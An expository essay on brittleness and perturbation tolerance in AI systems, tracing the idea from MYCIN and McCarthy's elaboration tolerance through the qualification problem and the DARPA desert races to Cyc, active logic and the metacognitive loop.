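# Brittleness and perturbation tolerance in AI systems

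## What do brittleness and perturbation tolerance mean?

In artificial intelligence, brittleness is the tendency of a system to fail abruptly when conditions move slightly outside those its designers planned for or its training covered. Perturbation tolerance is the ability to return quickly to the expected level of performance after such a change has reduced it. In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis (2005) proposed perturbation tolerance as the goal for designers who want to eliminate brittleness. Complaints about brittleness are older, and many of them came from experience with expert systems.

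MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984) reports that when a user enters cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended. McCarthy explains in *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, that the patient dies from the fluid that the damaged intestines keep losing while the antibiotic works.

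*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) uses the term "expert system" for a program that applies substantial knowledge of a specific area of expertise to a problem. It adds that such programs often succeed because of their narrow focus. MYCIN's knowledge took the form of rules, each with a pattern and an action. When a rule's pattern matched facts in the database, the program carried out the action. These rules produced the whole consultation, including the questions and the recommendation. The physician typed single words or stock phrases about symptoms, suspected organisms and laboratory results. MYCIN worked very well within its field. According to McCarthy, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

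MYCIN fails on cholera because its rules can refer only to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. They cannot refer to illness, death, doctors or hospitals, and MYCIN makes no prognosis. The physicians who supplied the rules had considered what each treatment would do to a patient, but the program contains only their conclusions, so it cannot register that a patient is getting worse.

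McCarthy called such programs brittle, by which he meant that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers first had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limitations. MYCIN has both faults. It was finished before researchers understood the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, and it returned "unrecognized response" when given the name of a new bacterium. Somebody would have to add the organism before MYCIN could help. This failure of scope is fairly harmless because the physician can see it. The cholera case, where MYCIN doesn't recognise its limitations, is worse because the output looks like any other recommendation.

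McCarthy did not think the cholera case settled whether MYCIN was usable. A physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea also needs treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. The specialists he consulted disagreed. Some would have let doctors buy the program if its database could be kept current, while others thought it fit only for experiments because it did not indicate the limits of its competence. On either view, the output is more dangerous when the person reading it knows less.

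*CYC*, an early paper on the project to give programs a large store of common-sense knowledge, treats brittleness as a fault of large software in general when it meets problems its builders did not foresee. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) writes as a systems engineer about hospitals and spacecraft as much as computers. He describes brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance once events push a system past its boundaries. MYCIN also fits that description, since a single typed word can take its performance from expert level to nothing.

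### Elaboration tolerance

McCarthy's answer to the problem of extending a program was a property he named elaboration tolerance. *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) defines it as the ability to accept changes to a representation of the facts about a subject without starting all over. His test case is an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the missionaries are ever outnumbered on either bank, the cannibals eat them.

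The computer scientist Saul Amarel had described each state of this puzzle with three numbers, the counts of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, some of them forbidden, and a student can easily write a program that searches them and finds a solution that takes eleven crossings.

One variant adds a sentence or two to the puzzle. There is one oar on each bank, and one person can cross with a single oar, but two people need both. A human solver soon sees that one cannibal can row over alone and bring back the second oar, after which the old solution works. Amarel's three numbers can't represent the oars, so a programmer would have to add at least a fourth number to every state and rewrite the rule for crossing. Changing the party to four missionaries and four cannibals (which makes the puzzle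 unsolvable) also takes one sentence in English, but in the formal version somebody has to find and replace the right 3s in the formulas. McCarthy compares such repairs to brain surgery, because they depend on knowing exactly what the existing formulas look like. In an elaboration-tolerant formalism, the programmer could add the new sentence without changing the old formulas. McCarthy admitted that he did not know how to write a formalism that could handle most of his own twenty or so variants.

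Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, present perturbation tolerance as an extension and generalisation of McCarthy's elaboration tolerance because, they say, McCarthy's concept applies only to formal, symbolic systems. A robot has sensors whose calibration drifts and parts that wear out, and it may need to cope with a changed world by altering those components rather than its formal reasoning.

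As well as changing the range of systems, the generalisation demands more of them. Elaboration tolerance is about how hard it is to edit a set of facts, and whoever makes the edit already knows what has changed. A perturbation-tolerant system has to notice that something is wrong without being told, and then do the editing itself.

### Recovery and resistance

Anderson and Perlis define a perturbation as any change that affects performance, whether it arises inside the system or in the world around it. Performance covers any measurable aspect of the system's operation, such as how fast it reasons, whether its inferences are valid, how often it completes its task, or how much reward it collects over time. Perturbation tolerance is the ability to quickly re-establish the desired or expected level of performance after a perturbation.

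This notion of performance is so broad that calling a system perturbation tolerant means little without a specified measure. In the cholera case, MYCIN's recommendation succeeds if the measure is whether the drug kills the bacteria, but is a disaster if the measure is whether the patient lives.

The definition also requires a result but doesn't specify how to achieve it. Anderson and Perlis argue that the system should notice when its performance falls short and make targeted changes to its own modules, and they propose a monitoring component, the metacognitive loop, to do this. That is a hypothesis about how to achieve perturbation tolerance. A program that recovered its performance through ordinary learning, without a monitor, would also satisfy the definition.

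Since a perturbation must affect performance, a change that a system absorbs without loss doesn't count as one. Anderson and colleagues accept this, and see no point in spending resources on noticing changes that don't affect performance. Perturbation tolerance therefore measures recovery, not resistance. Resistance is called robustness, which means keeping performance acceptable across a stated set of changes.

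Comparing systems only by how quickly they recover can be misleading. Suppose two systems face the same ten changes. The first is unharmed by nine and recovers slowly from the tenth, while the second is harmed by all ten but recovers quickly each time. By speed of recovery alone, the second is more perturbation tolerant, though it may well be the worse system. A fair test has to fix the list of changes beforehand and count the ones that did no harm.

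The same research group later defined "perturbation" differently. *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* (Schmill, Oates and colleagues, 2008) defines it as a change in the conditions under which an agent gained its competence. This definition no longer includes performance. The paper's example is a person who has spent a lifetime in the desert and is suddenly in the middle of a skating rink. The usual gait no longer works, the feedback from the body is strange, and the person becomes cautious and tries to learn to walk on ice.

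Both definitions cover that case, but they differ if the desert dweller happens to be wearing spiked boots and walks on as before. This is a perturbation in the 2008 sense because the conditions have changed, but not in the 2005 sense, because the walking did not suffer. Tolerance of perturbations in the 2008 sense would include the boots as well as the learning, which would blur the distinction between resisting a change and recovering from one. The 2005 definition keeps the two distinct, which is a good reason to prefer it.

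"Resilience", the word engineers use more often in this area, is ambiguous in the same way. Woods (2015) sorted its technical uses into four groups. In one it means rebound from trauma, and in another it is a synonym for robustness. Woods uses it to mean the opposite of brittleness, a system's ability to extend its capacity when surprises push it to its limits. He coined the term "graceful extensibility" for this ability because "resilience" already had too many meanings.

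### How small is a small change?

Anderson and Perlis describe a brittle system as one that fails utterly when an unanticipated perturbation takes it "even slightly" outside its task specifications. They don't say how to measure the size of such a change, but the measure can't depend on the change's effects. If a change counted as small only when it did little harm, no small change could cause a collapse, and brittleness would be impossible by definition.

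The size of a change is usually judged by how well people handle it. The oars count as a small change because they take a sentence or two to state and people cope with them, though they are a large change for Amarel's three-number representation. *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance and Reifying Contexts* (McCarthy, 1988) gives another example, a program that plans air travel from the official guide to schedules and prices. If newspapers reported that a summit meeting would open in Moscow on May 29, an experienced travel agent might route a client through another city. The program cannot represent this fact, so it would print the Moscow itinerary as usual.

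The reverse mismatch also occurs. If MYCIN's patient moves to a different hospital under a different physician, a good deal changes for the patient, but the program's advice stays the same because it has no variable for either.

Some changes can't be measured at all. Anderson and colleagues call them barrier perturbations. Their example is a program that takes requests in ordinary English and receives one in which a main word is missing from its vocabulary. It makes little sense to ask how big an unknown word is, but the program can't complete the request until it learns the word or the user rephrases. A missing fact can stop a chain of reasoning in the same way.

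A perturbation's rarity is also not a measure of its size. Woods treats events at the boundary as those that don't fit the model a system relies on, however often they occur. Cholera, for example, was a well-known disease when McCarthy tested MYCIN on it.

Calling a program "brittle" partly means that it categorizes the world differently from a person. A program that failed only where people also fail would mostly not be called brittle, however badly it failed. Robustness doesn't depend on human judgement in this way, because a robust design comes with a written list of the changes it should tolerate. But the guarantee covers only changes that somebody could write down.

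### A recovery curve

The word "recovery" can refer to several quantities, which an invented example helps to separate. Two systems earn a score out of 100 at every step of a task. System A normally scores 95 and System B scores 90. The same change then affects both, and an observer tracks their scores for 1,000 steps. A's score drops to 10 and stays there. B's score drops to 40, then rises linearly back to 90 over 200 steps.

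A loses 85 points a step for 1,000 steps, or 85,000 points in total. B's loss forms a triangle 50 points high and 200 steps long, so it totals ½ × 50 × 200 = 5,000 points. Anyone who had tested the two systems only before the change would have picked A, which led by five points a step. But in the 1,000 steps after the change, B collects 85,000 points and A collects 10,000. A would need 15,000 undisturbed steps to build up a lead of 75,000 points.

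In this pair, the system whose score falls further is also the one that fails to recover, but the two don't always go together. A third system, System C, normally scores 90, drops to 85 when the change comes, and stays there.

| System | Normal score | Lowest score | Depth of fall | Time to recover | Loss over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 10 | 85 | Does not recover | 85,000 |
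| B | 90 | 40 | 50 | 200 steps | 5,000 |
| C | 90 | 85 | 5 | Does not recover | 5,000 |

B and C lose the same amount. If 85 is an acceptable score, C is robust to this change, but it shows no perturbation tolerance because it never returns to 90. Which is better depends on the task. Over 10,000 steps, C's loss grows to 50,000 while B's stays at 5,000. But if a single step below 50 wrecks the equipment, even B's quick recovery is too late, and only C is acceptable.

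Anderson and colleagues use areas of this kind to put a value on a recovery mechanism. They calculate the area between the system's actual performance curve and the curve it would have followed without the intervention. If B would otherwise have stayed at 40, it would have lost 50,000 points over the 1,000 steps, and its recovery is worth 45,000. No single run produces both curves, so outside a controlled experiment the figure is an estimate.

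Time to recover also depends on what level of performance counts as recovery. System B regains a quarter of a point per step, so a user who is content with a score of 80 has the system back after 160 steps. Anderson and Perlis write of "desired/expected" performance as if the two were the same, which they often are, though they can differ. If System A lowered its own prediction to 10 after a few hundred bad steps, it would then be performing exactly as expected, but no user would call that a recovery. The level therefore has to be the one from before the change, or one set by somebody outside the system.

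Even B, which recovers, is brittle in Woods's sense because it suddenly lost more than half its score. Perturbation tolerance limits how long such a collapse lasts, so a system can be very tolerant and still collapse often.

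## Why not foresee every contingency?

The obvious repair for MYCIN's cholera failure is for somebody to add the missing facts about dehydration. Schmill and colleagues use the term "defensive design" for this way of working, in which engineers try to list the ways a system might fail and build in a response to each. Anderson and Perlis think designers should put their effort elsewhere. Spelled out, their argument runs as follows:

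1. The circumstances that can affect whether a system succeeds are open-ended.
2. Designers can list only some of them in advance.
3. A circumstance missing from the list can stop the system altogether.
4. Designers should therefore put their effort into helping systems recover from whatever the list leaves out.

Anderson and Perlis grant that designers may often be able to anticipate a system's problems and build a mechanism for each, and only "doubt" that this will be the most effective strategy in the long run. Later papers from the same circle are blunter. Cox and Perlis, in *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, write that covering every possible failure state "has proven intractable", though they cite no attempt that failed. Brody, Clausner and colleagues (2018), in *AI's Missing Real-World Connection, and Its Essential and Multifaceted Roles*, concede that designers can fix any particular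 failure by hard-coding a solution, but object that somebody has to anticipate or observe the failure first.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion, because an incomplete list of contingencies can still cover nearly everything that happens. The conclusion also requires that an hour spent on recovery prevents more loss than an hour spent on the list.

### The qualification problem

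The first premise has a long history in AI. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, called it the qualification problem. However many preconditions a rule about an action includes, something else could still make the action fail. His example is the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which mentions a boat but doesn't explain how boats work, so a program needs a general rule. The simplest is that if people get into a boat at one point on the shore, somebody propels it to another, and they get out, they are now at the second point.

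That rule fails if the boat leaks. A programmer can add that the boat must not leak and must have oars, but a determined critic can always think of another exception. McCarthy's critic, for example, insists that no passing hawk may drop a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

The better-known example, which later writers also credit to McCarthy, is a potato in a car's tailpipe. A driver who turns the key assumes that the tank has fuel, the battery is connected and the tailpipe is clear. A potato in the pipe would keep the engine from starting, but drivers don't check for one before every trip. A driver who did would have equally good reason to check for countless other unlikely problems, and would never leave.

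A short rule is false because it leaves out exceptions, and no one can write a rule that includes them all. Even a very long rule would be useless in practice if the agent had to confirm each condition before acting.

McCarthy proposed a way to act without the complete list, which he called circumscription. The reasoner jumps to the conclusion that the cases it knows of are the only ones. Suppose P(x) means "x can stop the boat from crossing", and a program knows two such things, a leak and a lack of oars. Circumscription lets it assume every sentence of the form

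[φ(leak) ∧ φ(lack of oars)] ⊃ ∀x [P(x) ⊃ φ(x)]

where ⊃ means "implies" and φ can be any property. Let φ(x) be "x is a leak or a lack of oars". The left side is then trivially true, so the right side follows: anything that can stop the boat is one of those two. The program checks for both, finds neither, and concludes that the boat will cross.

In circumscription, unlike in ordinary deduction, a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. Adding the hawk to the program's premises gives it three possible obstacles to check for, so checking for two is no longer enough to conclude that the boat will cross. McCarthy was clear that conclusions reached by circumscription are only conjectures.

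An agent that acts on conjectures will sometimes be wrong, and circumscription has no way to detect that the boat has stopped in midstream. Anderson and Perlis want agents to have a component that detects such failures. The qualification problem supports them on this point, because it means that any agent, however well informed, will have to act on an incomplete list of what could go wrong.

McCarthy's example is much weaker support for the claim about where to put the effort. He was asking what a program must be able to express, and for that purpose a one-in-a-billion exception works as well as a common one. But a boat builder deciding where to put effort could ignore hawks and lose very few boats.

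### The fence and the satellite

Anderson and Perlis illustrate the third premise with two failures. One comes from the Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles held in 2004 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. All fifteen entries had qualified by completing a mile-long obstacle course, as Schmill and colleagues point out, but all of them failed on the longer course. One kept trying to drive through a fence it could not detect.

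Anderson and Perlis suggest that if the vehicle had known it was supposed to make forward progress, and had noticed that it wasn't, it would have taken the first step toward overcoming the problem. Brody and colleagues, apparently describing the same robot, add that its wheels were still spinning, so nothing seemed wrong. A monitor that compared expected and actual wheel speed would therefore have found no anomaly at the fence. It would have needed an expectation about the vehicle's position, and somebody would have had to think of that beforehand.

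Still, the expectation that a vehicle will move when it tries to drive forward is simple, and it covers many failures. If the vehicle doesn't move, it has a problem, whether the cause is a fence, soft sand or one of the embankments on which several entries got stuck. A designer who listed obstacles by type would have to list each of these separately.

Noticing the problem would not have helped every vehicle. A vehicle stopped by a fence can back up and try another way round, but some of the fifteen had mechanical failures, and a vehicle that correctly diagnoses a broken part still can't drive. The count of fifteen shows how hard the course was but overstates how many vehicles better self-monitoring might have helped.

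The other case is a satellite whose controllers told it to turn and look at an object away from Earth, but not to turn back afterwards. Once it had turned, they could not send it any more commands, and they lost it. Anderson and Perlis don't name the satellite, give a date or cite a report. Brody and colleagues mention a lunar probe that lost contact after a series of malfunctions, and say it could have avoided this if it had known that facing Earth was a priority. That may be the same spacecraft, though a series of malfunctions doesn't sound like one forgotten command.

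Because the satellite isn't named, readers can't check whether it had a routine for finding Earth. If it had none, its designers overlooked an elementary precaution. If it had one that didn't work, the case shows that recovery can fail too. Named spacecraft provide examples of both such routines and their failure.

In 2023, a mistaken command pointed Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth. According to Hackaday's *Voyager Command Glitch Causes Unplanned Pause in Communications* (2023), NASA had considered this possibility and given the spacecraft a routine for it. Several times a year, Voyager 2 finds the bright star Canopus with its star tracker, uses the star to work out where Earth is, and turns towards Earth. The next run was due on October 15, about two and a half months away. Controllers reached the spacecraft sooner, in early August, with a high-power transmission.

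The Venus mapper Magellan lost contact in 1990 after it turned to take a star calibration. JPL's *Magellan's Venus Mapper Lost* (1990) reported that project officials believed the spacecraft had picked the wrong guide star and entered a protective mode, and that it would begin searching for Earth that evening.

Voyager 1 lost radio contact with Earth on its way to Saturn. It had turned away from Earth to correct its course, and an automatic program should have turned it back. JPL's *Radio Contact with Voyager 1 Lost* says that this apparently did not happen, although a tracking station in Spain picked up a very weak signal hours later.

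The routines on Voyager 2 and Magellan are defensive design, since engineers foresaw a loss of contact and wrote a response. They also do almost exactly what Anderson and Perlis wanted the lost satellite to do, which was to expect frequent communication from Earth and use that expectation to recover. The engineers had to foresee the loss of contact but not its cause, because a search for Earth works whether a forgotten command, a mistaken command or the wrong star made the spacecraft turn away.

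Schmill and colleagues offer the most promising idea in the case for recovery. They argue that many perturbations may be possible in a given domain, but that these cause failures in a limited number of ways, and that the number of useful coping strategies is generally smaller still. Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, in *The Metacognitive Loop*, likewise contend that intelligent systems need only a finite set of strategies for handling anomalies. On this view, the designer still writes a list, but it covers effects and responses and is supposed to be far shorter than a list of causes.

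We need experiments to find out whether the short list is enough. The qualification problem applies to this list too, because recovery is an action with its own preconditions. A search for Earth, for example, needs a working star tracker and fuel for the thrusters. Voyager 1's turn back to Earth failed for a reason its programmers had presumably not listed.

### The 2005 race

The second Grand Challenge, in October 2005, is the best evidence against giving up on foresight. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and all but one of the 23 that started went further than the best entry in 2004, which had covered less than eight miles.

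The winner was Stanley, a modified Volkswagen that Sebastian Thrun's team built at Stanford University. Much of its success came from work before the race, when the team tested the car in the desert, recorded its sensor data and corrected the errors they found. One serious error was that the software detected obstacles that weren't there. Stanley's lasers scanned the ground as it moved, and the software combined scans from slightly different moments into a map. If the car pitched on a bump and the software's estimate of the angle was slightly off, two scans of the same flat road gave different heights, and the software mistook the difference for an obstacle.

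The team responded with a model that estimated how uncertain each height comparison was, given the time between the two scans, and reported an obstacle only when the difference was too large for that uncertainty to explain. They tuned the model on recordings of a human driver, treating the ground the person had driven over as safe. This removed nearly all the false obstacles.

Stanley also adjusted itself during the race. Its lasers could detect drivable ground only a short distance ahead, which limited how fast it could safely go. A camera had a longer range, so the software learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found drivable and looked for similar colours in the distance. It kept relearning them as the surface changed. The car also slowed down when the ride became rough.

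These adjustments helped Stanley go faster more than they helped it finish. The team used the camera to decide how fast Stanley could go, and relied on the lasers to steer around obstacles. The relearning also depended on foresight. The engineers knew that roads differ in colour and wrote a procedure for that particular variation, so Stanley did not have to identify colour as the problem.

The race was a favourable setting for this approach. The organisers gave every team a file of GPS waypoints two hours before the start, so no vehicle had to find its own route. The teams could also learn from the failures of 2004, and knew they would face the same kind of terrain. Even so, 18 of the 23 starters didn't finish. But the best vehicles went from under eight miles to 132 after a year and a half of defensive design, which suggests that the approach was not hopeless for desert driving.

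### Cyc

Another way to handle unlisted circumstances is to give a program enough general knowledge to work out a response. Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to do this. In *CYC*, Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd attribute the brittleness of existing programs to a lack of general knowledge, and plan to have people enter that knowledge over the following decade. This approach challenges the third premise of Anderson and Perlis's argument, because a program that knew enough could deduce what to do in a circumstance nobody had listed. For example, a medical program that knew people die of dehydration would not need a separate warning about cholera.

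*CYC* starts from how people cope with the unexpected. When their specialised knowledge doesn't apply, they fall back on more general knowledge, though reluctantly, because it is less powerful. This includes facts found in an encyclopaedia and common sense that an encyclopaedia would leave out, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. People can also draw analogies from specialised knowledge of an unrelated field.

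Cyc was to find analogies by comparing records. Each concept has a record with named slots, and each slot holds a value. In the records for irrigation and rain, water is the thing transported, the ground is its destination, plants are the recipients, and the process helps them grow. In the record for teaching, students are the recipients, and the process helps them learn. Its slots match those for irrigation, but the values differ. The program can pair the values, plants with students and growing with learning, and use the pairs to transfer further knowledge between the two concepts.

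The paper's longest example compares medicine to warfare. Bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers, infection to invasion, and drugs to weapons. If Cyc had a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, it could suggest creating one and make most of the substitutions itself. The same comparison could help a doctor who had run out of ideas, since advice about containing an enemy might suggest containing the infection.

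An analogy of this kind is only a suggestion and has to be checked. *CYC* also proposes, by analogy with warfare, giving an infection some minor chances in order to learn how it behaves. A physician would want to know a good deal about the infection and the patient before following that advice, though it may be sound for a general. The paper notes that juries have twelve members and doughnuts come in twelves, which is a useless match between slots. The authors expected to need separate rules for deciding when an analogy was worth pursuing.

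By 1995, Lenat estimated that hand-coding Cyc had taken about a hundred person-years and produced roughly a million axioms covering some hundred thousand concepts. The project continued well beyond its first decade and showed that people could write down common sense on a large scale.

It is unclear whether that cured brittleness, and later assessments of the field are discouraging. Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, found substantial progress in four areas but described progress overall as frustratingly slow. SpaceDaily's *Teaching machines common sense reasoning*, which quotes a DARPA programme manager, says that earlier efforts to encode or collect common sense produced useful results but were held back by brittleness and a lack of semantic understanding. Both assess a whole line of research and give no measurements of Cyc.

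Perlis (2016), in *Five Dimensions of Reasoning in the Wild*, makes a more specific objection, using an example from the computer scientist Patrick Winston. A new table saw carries a label warning against wearing gloves. The owner is puzzled, because gloves protect hands, but then pictures the spinning blade catching a glove and dragging the hand in. Perlis argues that routine facts don't settle whether gloves are dangerous here, since gloves do protect against knives and a sawtooth might simply rip through the fabric. The owner needs something like a mental simulation of the glove meeting the blade.

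Perlis argues that even Cyc can't handle this problem in general, but he reports no test, and he isn't a neutral judge because he co-authored the rival proposal. Even if Cyc missed this one inference, the knowledge already in it could still have been worth adding. But the example does show a difficulty with falling back on general knowledge. The most obvious general fact, that gloves protect hands, supports the dangerous choice, so a program may need a lot more knowledge before its fallback is safer than stopping to ask.

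This reflects a disagreement about what common sense is. For Lenat and his co-authors, it is largely a body of knowledge. Anderson and Perlis think the common sense needed to cope with perturbations is largely the ability to notice that something is amiss, assess it and guide a solution into place. The two could work together, since a system that notices a problem still needs knowledge to diagnose it. Training a language model on a vast body of text is a more recent attempt to rely on broad knowledge without coding it by hand.

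### When is a longer list worth writing?

The first three premises imply that no list of contingencies is complete. To reach the conclusion, a designer also needs to know how the remaining failures are distributed. Suppose two delivery robots each fail on one trip in ten.

Half of the first robot's failures have one cause, a quarter have a second, an eighth have a third, and so on. If its designers deal with the ten most common causes, only 1/1,024 of the failures remain, or about one failure in every 10,000 trips. The second robot has a million possible causes of failure, all equally likely. If its designers deal with 10,000 of them, its failure rate falls only from 10% to 9.9%.

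If a general recovery routine rescues half of all failed trips, whatever the cause, it is worth as much as fixing the first robot's most common problem, or half a million of the second robot's problems. In practice, designers can't complete the list of problems for either robot, but only the second robot's designers have a strong reason to stop adding to it.

Anderson and Perlis report a suggestion that designing systems to monitor themselves would also help engineers foresee problems at the design stage, because they would have to think carefully about what the system should expect in each state. For example, an engineer who writes down that a vehicle's position should change whenever it drives forward may well ask what happens at a fence.

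Test records give a designer some idea of which robot they have. The Good–Turing estimate, a rule from statistics, estimates the chance that the next failure will have a new cause as the share of recorded failures whose cause has appeared exactly once. If ten of 50 recorded failures have causes that appeared only once, the chance is about 20%. If nearly every failure has a new cause, adding to the list will achieve little.

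That estimate assumes that the system will keep meeting the conditions it was tested in. Anderson and Perlis imagine a Mars rover that classifies rock samples with over 90% accuracy at a desert test site on Earth, but labels nearly everything "unknown" on Mars. The rover is working exactly as its designers intended, and no number of extra trials on the same desert rocks would have revealed the problem.

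## How can an agent recover from a change nobody described?

The imagined Mars rover keeps labelling rocks "unknown" because its designers wrote no instructions for rocks outside its categories. Anderson and Perlis would add their metacognitive loop to monitor and adjust the rest of the system. In *A Review of Recent Research in Metareasoning and Metalearning*, Anderson and Oates (2007) describe a monitor that receives information about the state of another part of the system and controls that part in return. They call this arrangement metacognitive when the monitored part does cognitive work, such as planning or learning. A thermostat controlling a furnace isn't metacognitive, because a furnace doesn't plan or learn. In papers on the loop, the monitored system is called the "host".

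### Note, assess, guide

The loop has three steps: note an anomaly, assess it, and guide a response into place.

To note an anomaly, the loop needs expectations, which are stored predictions about the host. Anderson and colleagues want a system to attach expectations to every action it takes, and to have more general ones about what happens when it is working properly. An expectation might be that a sensor reading will rise at a certain rate, or that an action will reach its goal before a deadline. The designer supplies the first expectations, and the system can later adjust them or learn new ones. Any departure from an expectation is an anomaly, even if the system is progressing faster than predicted.

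To assess the anomaly, the loop estimates how serious it is, whether it needs attention at once, and what probably caused it.

The loop chooses a response and makes sure the host carries it out. It can complete some repairs itself, such as correcting a stored belief. Others take longer, such as retraining a neural network that controls movement. The loop then checks whether the response works. If it doesn't, the loop tries the next one, and may eventually ask for help, stop, or move the host to another task.

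A loop that monitors its own repairs could get stuck making repairs, with each failed one producing a new anomaly. Anderson and Perlis guard against this by treating a lack of progress as an anomaly too. After enough time without progress on a goal, the system has to abandon the goal, postpone it or seek help. The time limit can depend on how important the goal is.

Some anomalies are false alarms, and responding to them reduces performance. Suppose that over some period the loop makes D correct detections, which each improve performance by V on average, and raises F false alarms, which each reduce it by I. Anderson and colleagues calculate that the loop improves performance overall when D × V > F × I, ignoring the resources needed to run it. For example, twenty false alarms that each lose 10 points would cancel out one correct detection that gains 200.

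### Active logic

The first form of the loop used active logic, a formalism that Perlis and others had been developing since the late 1980s. In active logic, every inference takes one time step. In an example from Perlis and Cox (2012), *Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition*, a program has P, "if P then Q" and "if Q then R" at step 1. It derives Q at step 2 and R at step 3, whereas the programming language Prolog would conclude R immediately. If Now(i) is in the database at step i, a clock rule puts Now(i + 1) there at the next step. Most other beliefs carry over unchanged.

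Reasoning one step at a time helps with contradictions. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. Suppose a database contains both "the train is in Boston" and "the train is not in Boston". The first sentence implies that the train is in Boston or the moon is made of cheese. The second rules out the train being in Boston, so the moon must be made of cheese. The same argument would prove any other sentence. A database that takes in sensor readings will eventually contain a contradiction, and no general procedure can check a sufficiently rich database for consistency.

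In active logic, if P and ¬P (not P) are both present at step i, the program records Contra(i, P, ¬P) at step i + 1. The rule that carries beliefs to the next step skips any belief whose negation is also present, so P and ¬P both drop out. The argument about the moon needs two steps, and "the train is not in Boston" is gone by the second. The program can then look for evidence about which belief to restore, or do without both.

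The rule catches only direct contradictions. If several beliefs jointly imply a contradiction that the program hasn't derived yet, it keeps reasoning with them. Anderson and Perlis accept this, because an indirect contradiction that causes trouble may eventually show up as a direct one, and because no agent can examine all the consequences of its beliefs.

They illustrate the method with a late lunch guest. Person B is at a restaurant and expects to see person A at noon. B also has a rule that turns an expectation into a belief when the expected time comes. For readability, each step takes a minute.

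| Time | What happens in B's reasoning |
|---|---|
| 11:59 | B has ¬See(A) and expects See(A) at 12:00 |
| 12:00 | The expected time arrives, so the rule applies |
| 12:01 | B derives Assert(See(A)) |
| 12:02 | See(A) enters the database, alongside ¬See(A) |
| 12:03 | B records Contra(12:02, See(A), ¬See(A)), and both beliefs drop out |

B then compares the anomaly with a stored list of types and finds that it is a missed appointment. The list gives options for each type, and the first for a missed appointment is to phone A. If the anomaly had matched no type, B would have fallen back on asking for help, using trial and error, putting the task on hold, giving up, or ignoring the problem.

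This method requires the program to assert its prediction as a fact before an observation can contradict it, so for one step B's database wrongly lists A as in view. If B also had a rule for greeting A on sight, the basic inference rule of the 2005 paper would produce the greeting at 12:03, even though nobody is there. According to Perlis and Cox, active logic tightly controls what a program can derive from a direct contradiction, and such controls might prevent the mistaken greeting.

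### ALFRED

ALFRED (Active Logic For Reason Enhanced Dialog) translates typed English into commands for other programs, such as a train simulator. If a user types "Send the Metro to Boston", an ordinary dialogue program may only report that it can't process the request. ALFRED expects to find every word in its dictionary, so it treats the missing word as an anomaly and asks what "Metro" means. The user explains that it is another name for the Metroliner, a train already in the dictionary, and ALFRED carries out the request. It can learn new commands the same way, as long as the user can explain them in terms of old ones.

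ALFRED can ask this question because it separately stores a word's spelling, the concept the word expresses and the thing it refers to. It can therefore represent a word when it has only the spelling. MYCIN could only reject the name of a new bacterium, even if the physician at the keyboard could have explained it.

ALFRED also expects an answer within a set time. If none comes, it repeats the question. If the user still doesn't reply, it asks whether everything is all right and then stops expecting an answer.

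ALFRED's programmers did not have to foresee the word "Metro", but they did have to foresee unknown words.

### The three ontologies

The researchers first built a separate loop for each host. They then tried to build one general loop that could work with many hosts, and gave it three linked ontologies, or hierarchies of concepts. The ontology of indications contains signs that something is wrong, the ontology of failures contains possible causes, and the ontology of responses contains remedies. The host's expectations connect to the indications, and the repairs it can carry out connect to the responses. The concepts in between are meant to apply to any host.

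Earlier loops went straight from indications to responses. In *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition*, Anderson, Schmill and colleagues explain that they added failures as a step between the two because one indication can have several causes, and one cause can produce several indications.

Schmill and colleagues trace an example through the ontologies. A program moves around a grid of squares, some of which contain rewards. It uses Q-learning, so it keeps a table of estimates, called Q values, of how much reward each action in each square will eventually bring. As it moves into a square that should contain a reward, it expects the reward to arrive, its horizontal position to fall by one, and its vertical position to stay the same. But somebody has moved the reward. The position readings are as expected, but no reward arrives.

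1. **Note.** The violated expectation concerned a reward, and the reading stayed unchanged when it should have changed. Together these raise the probability of the indication "reward not received".
2. **Assess.** That indication has links to two failures, "sensor failure" and "model error". One kind of model error is "predictive model failure", which here means that the Q values no longer fit the world.
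3. **Guide.** Predictive model failure leads to "modify predictive models", and from there to repairs that a Q-learner can make. It can clear its Q values and start again, raise its learning rate so that new experience counts for more, or explore more by taking random actions more often.

The designer has to declare that the host uses reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the loop would assign a probability of zero that clearing the Q values would help.

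In this version the ontologies form a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. Cox and Perlis explain that each variable is either true or false. An indication is true if the loop has observed the sign, a failure is true if it has occurred, and a response is true if it is likely to repair the failure. The loop can observe only the indications, so it calculates probabilities for the failures and responses.

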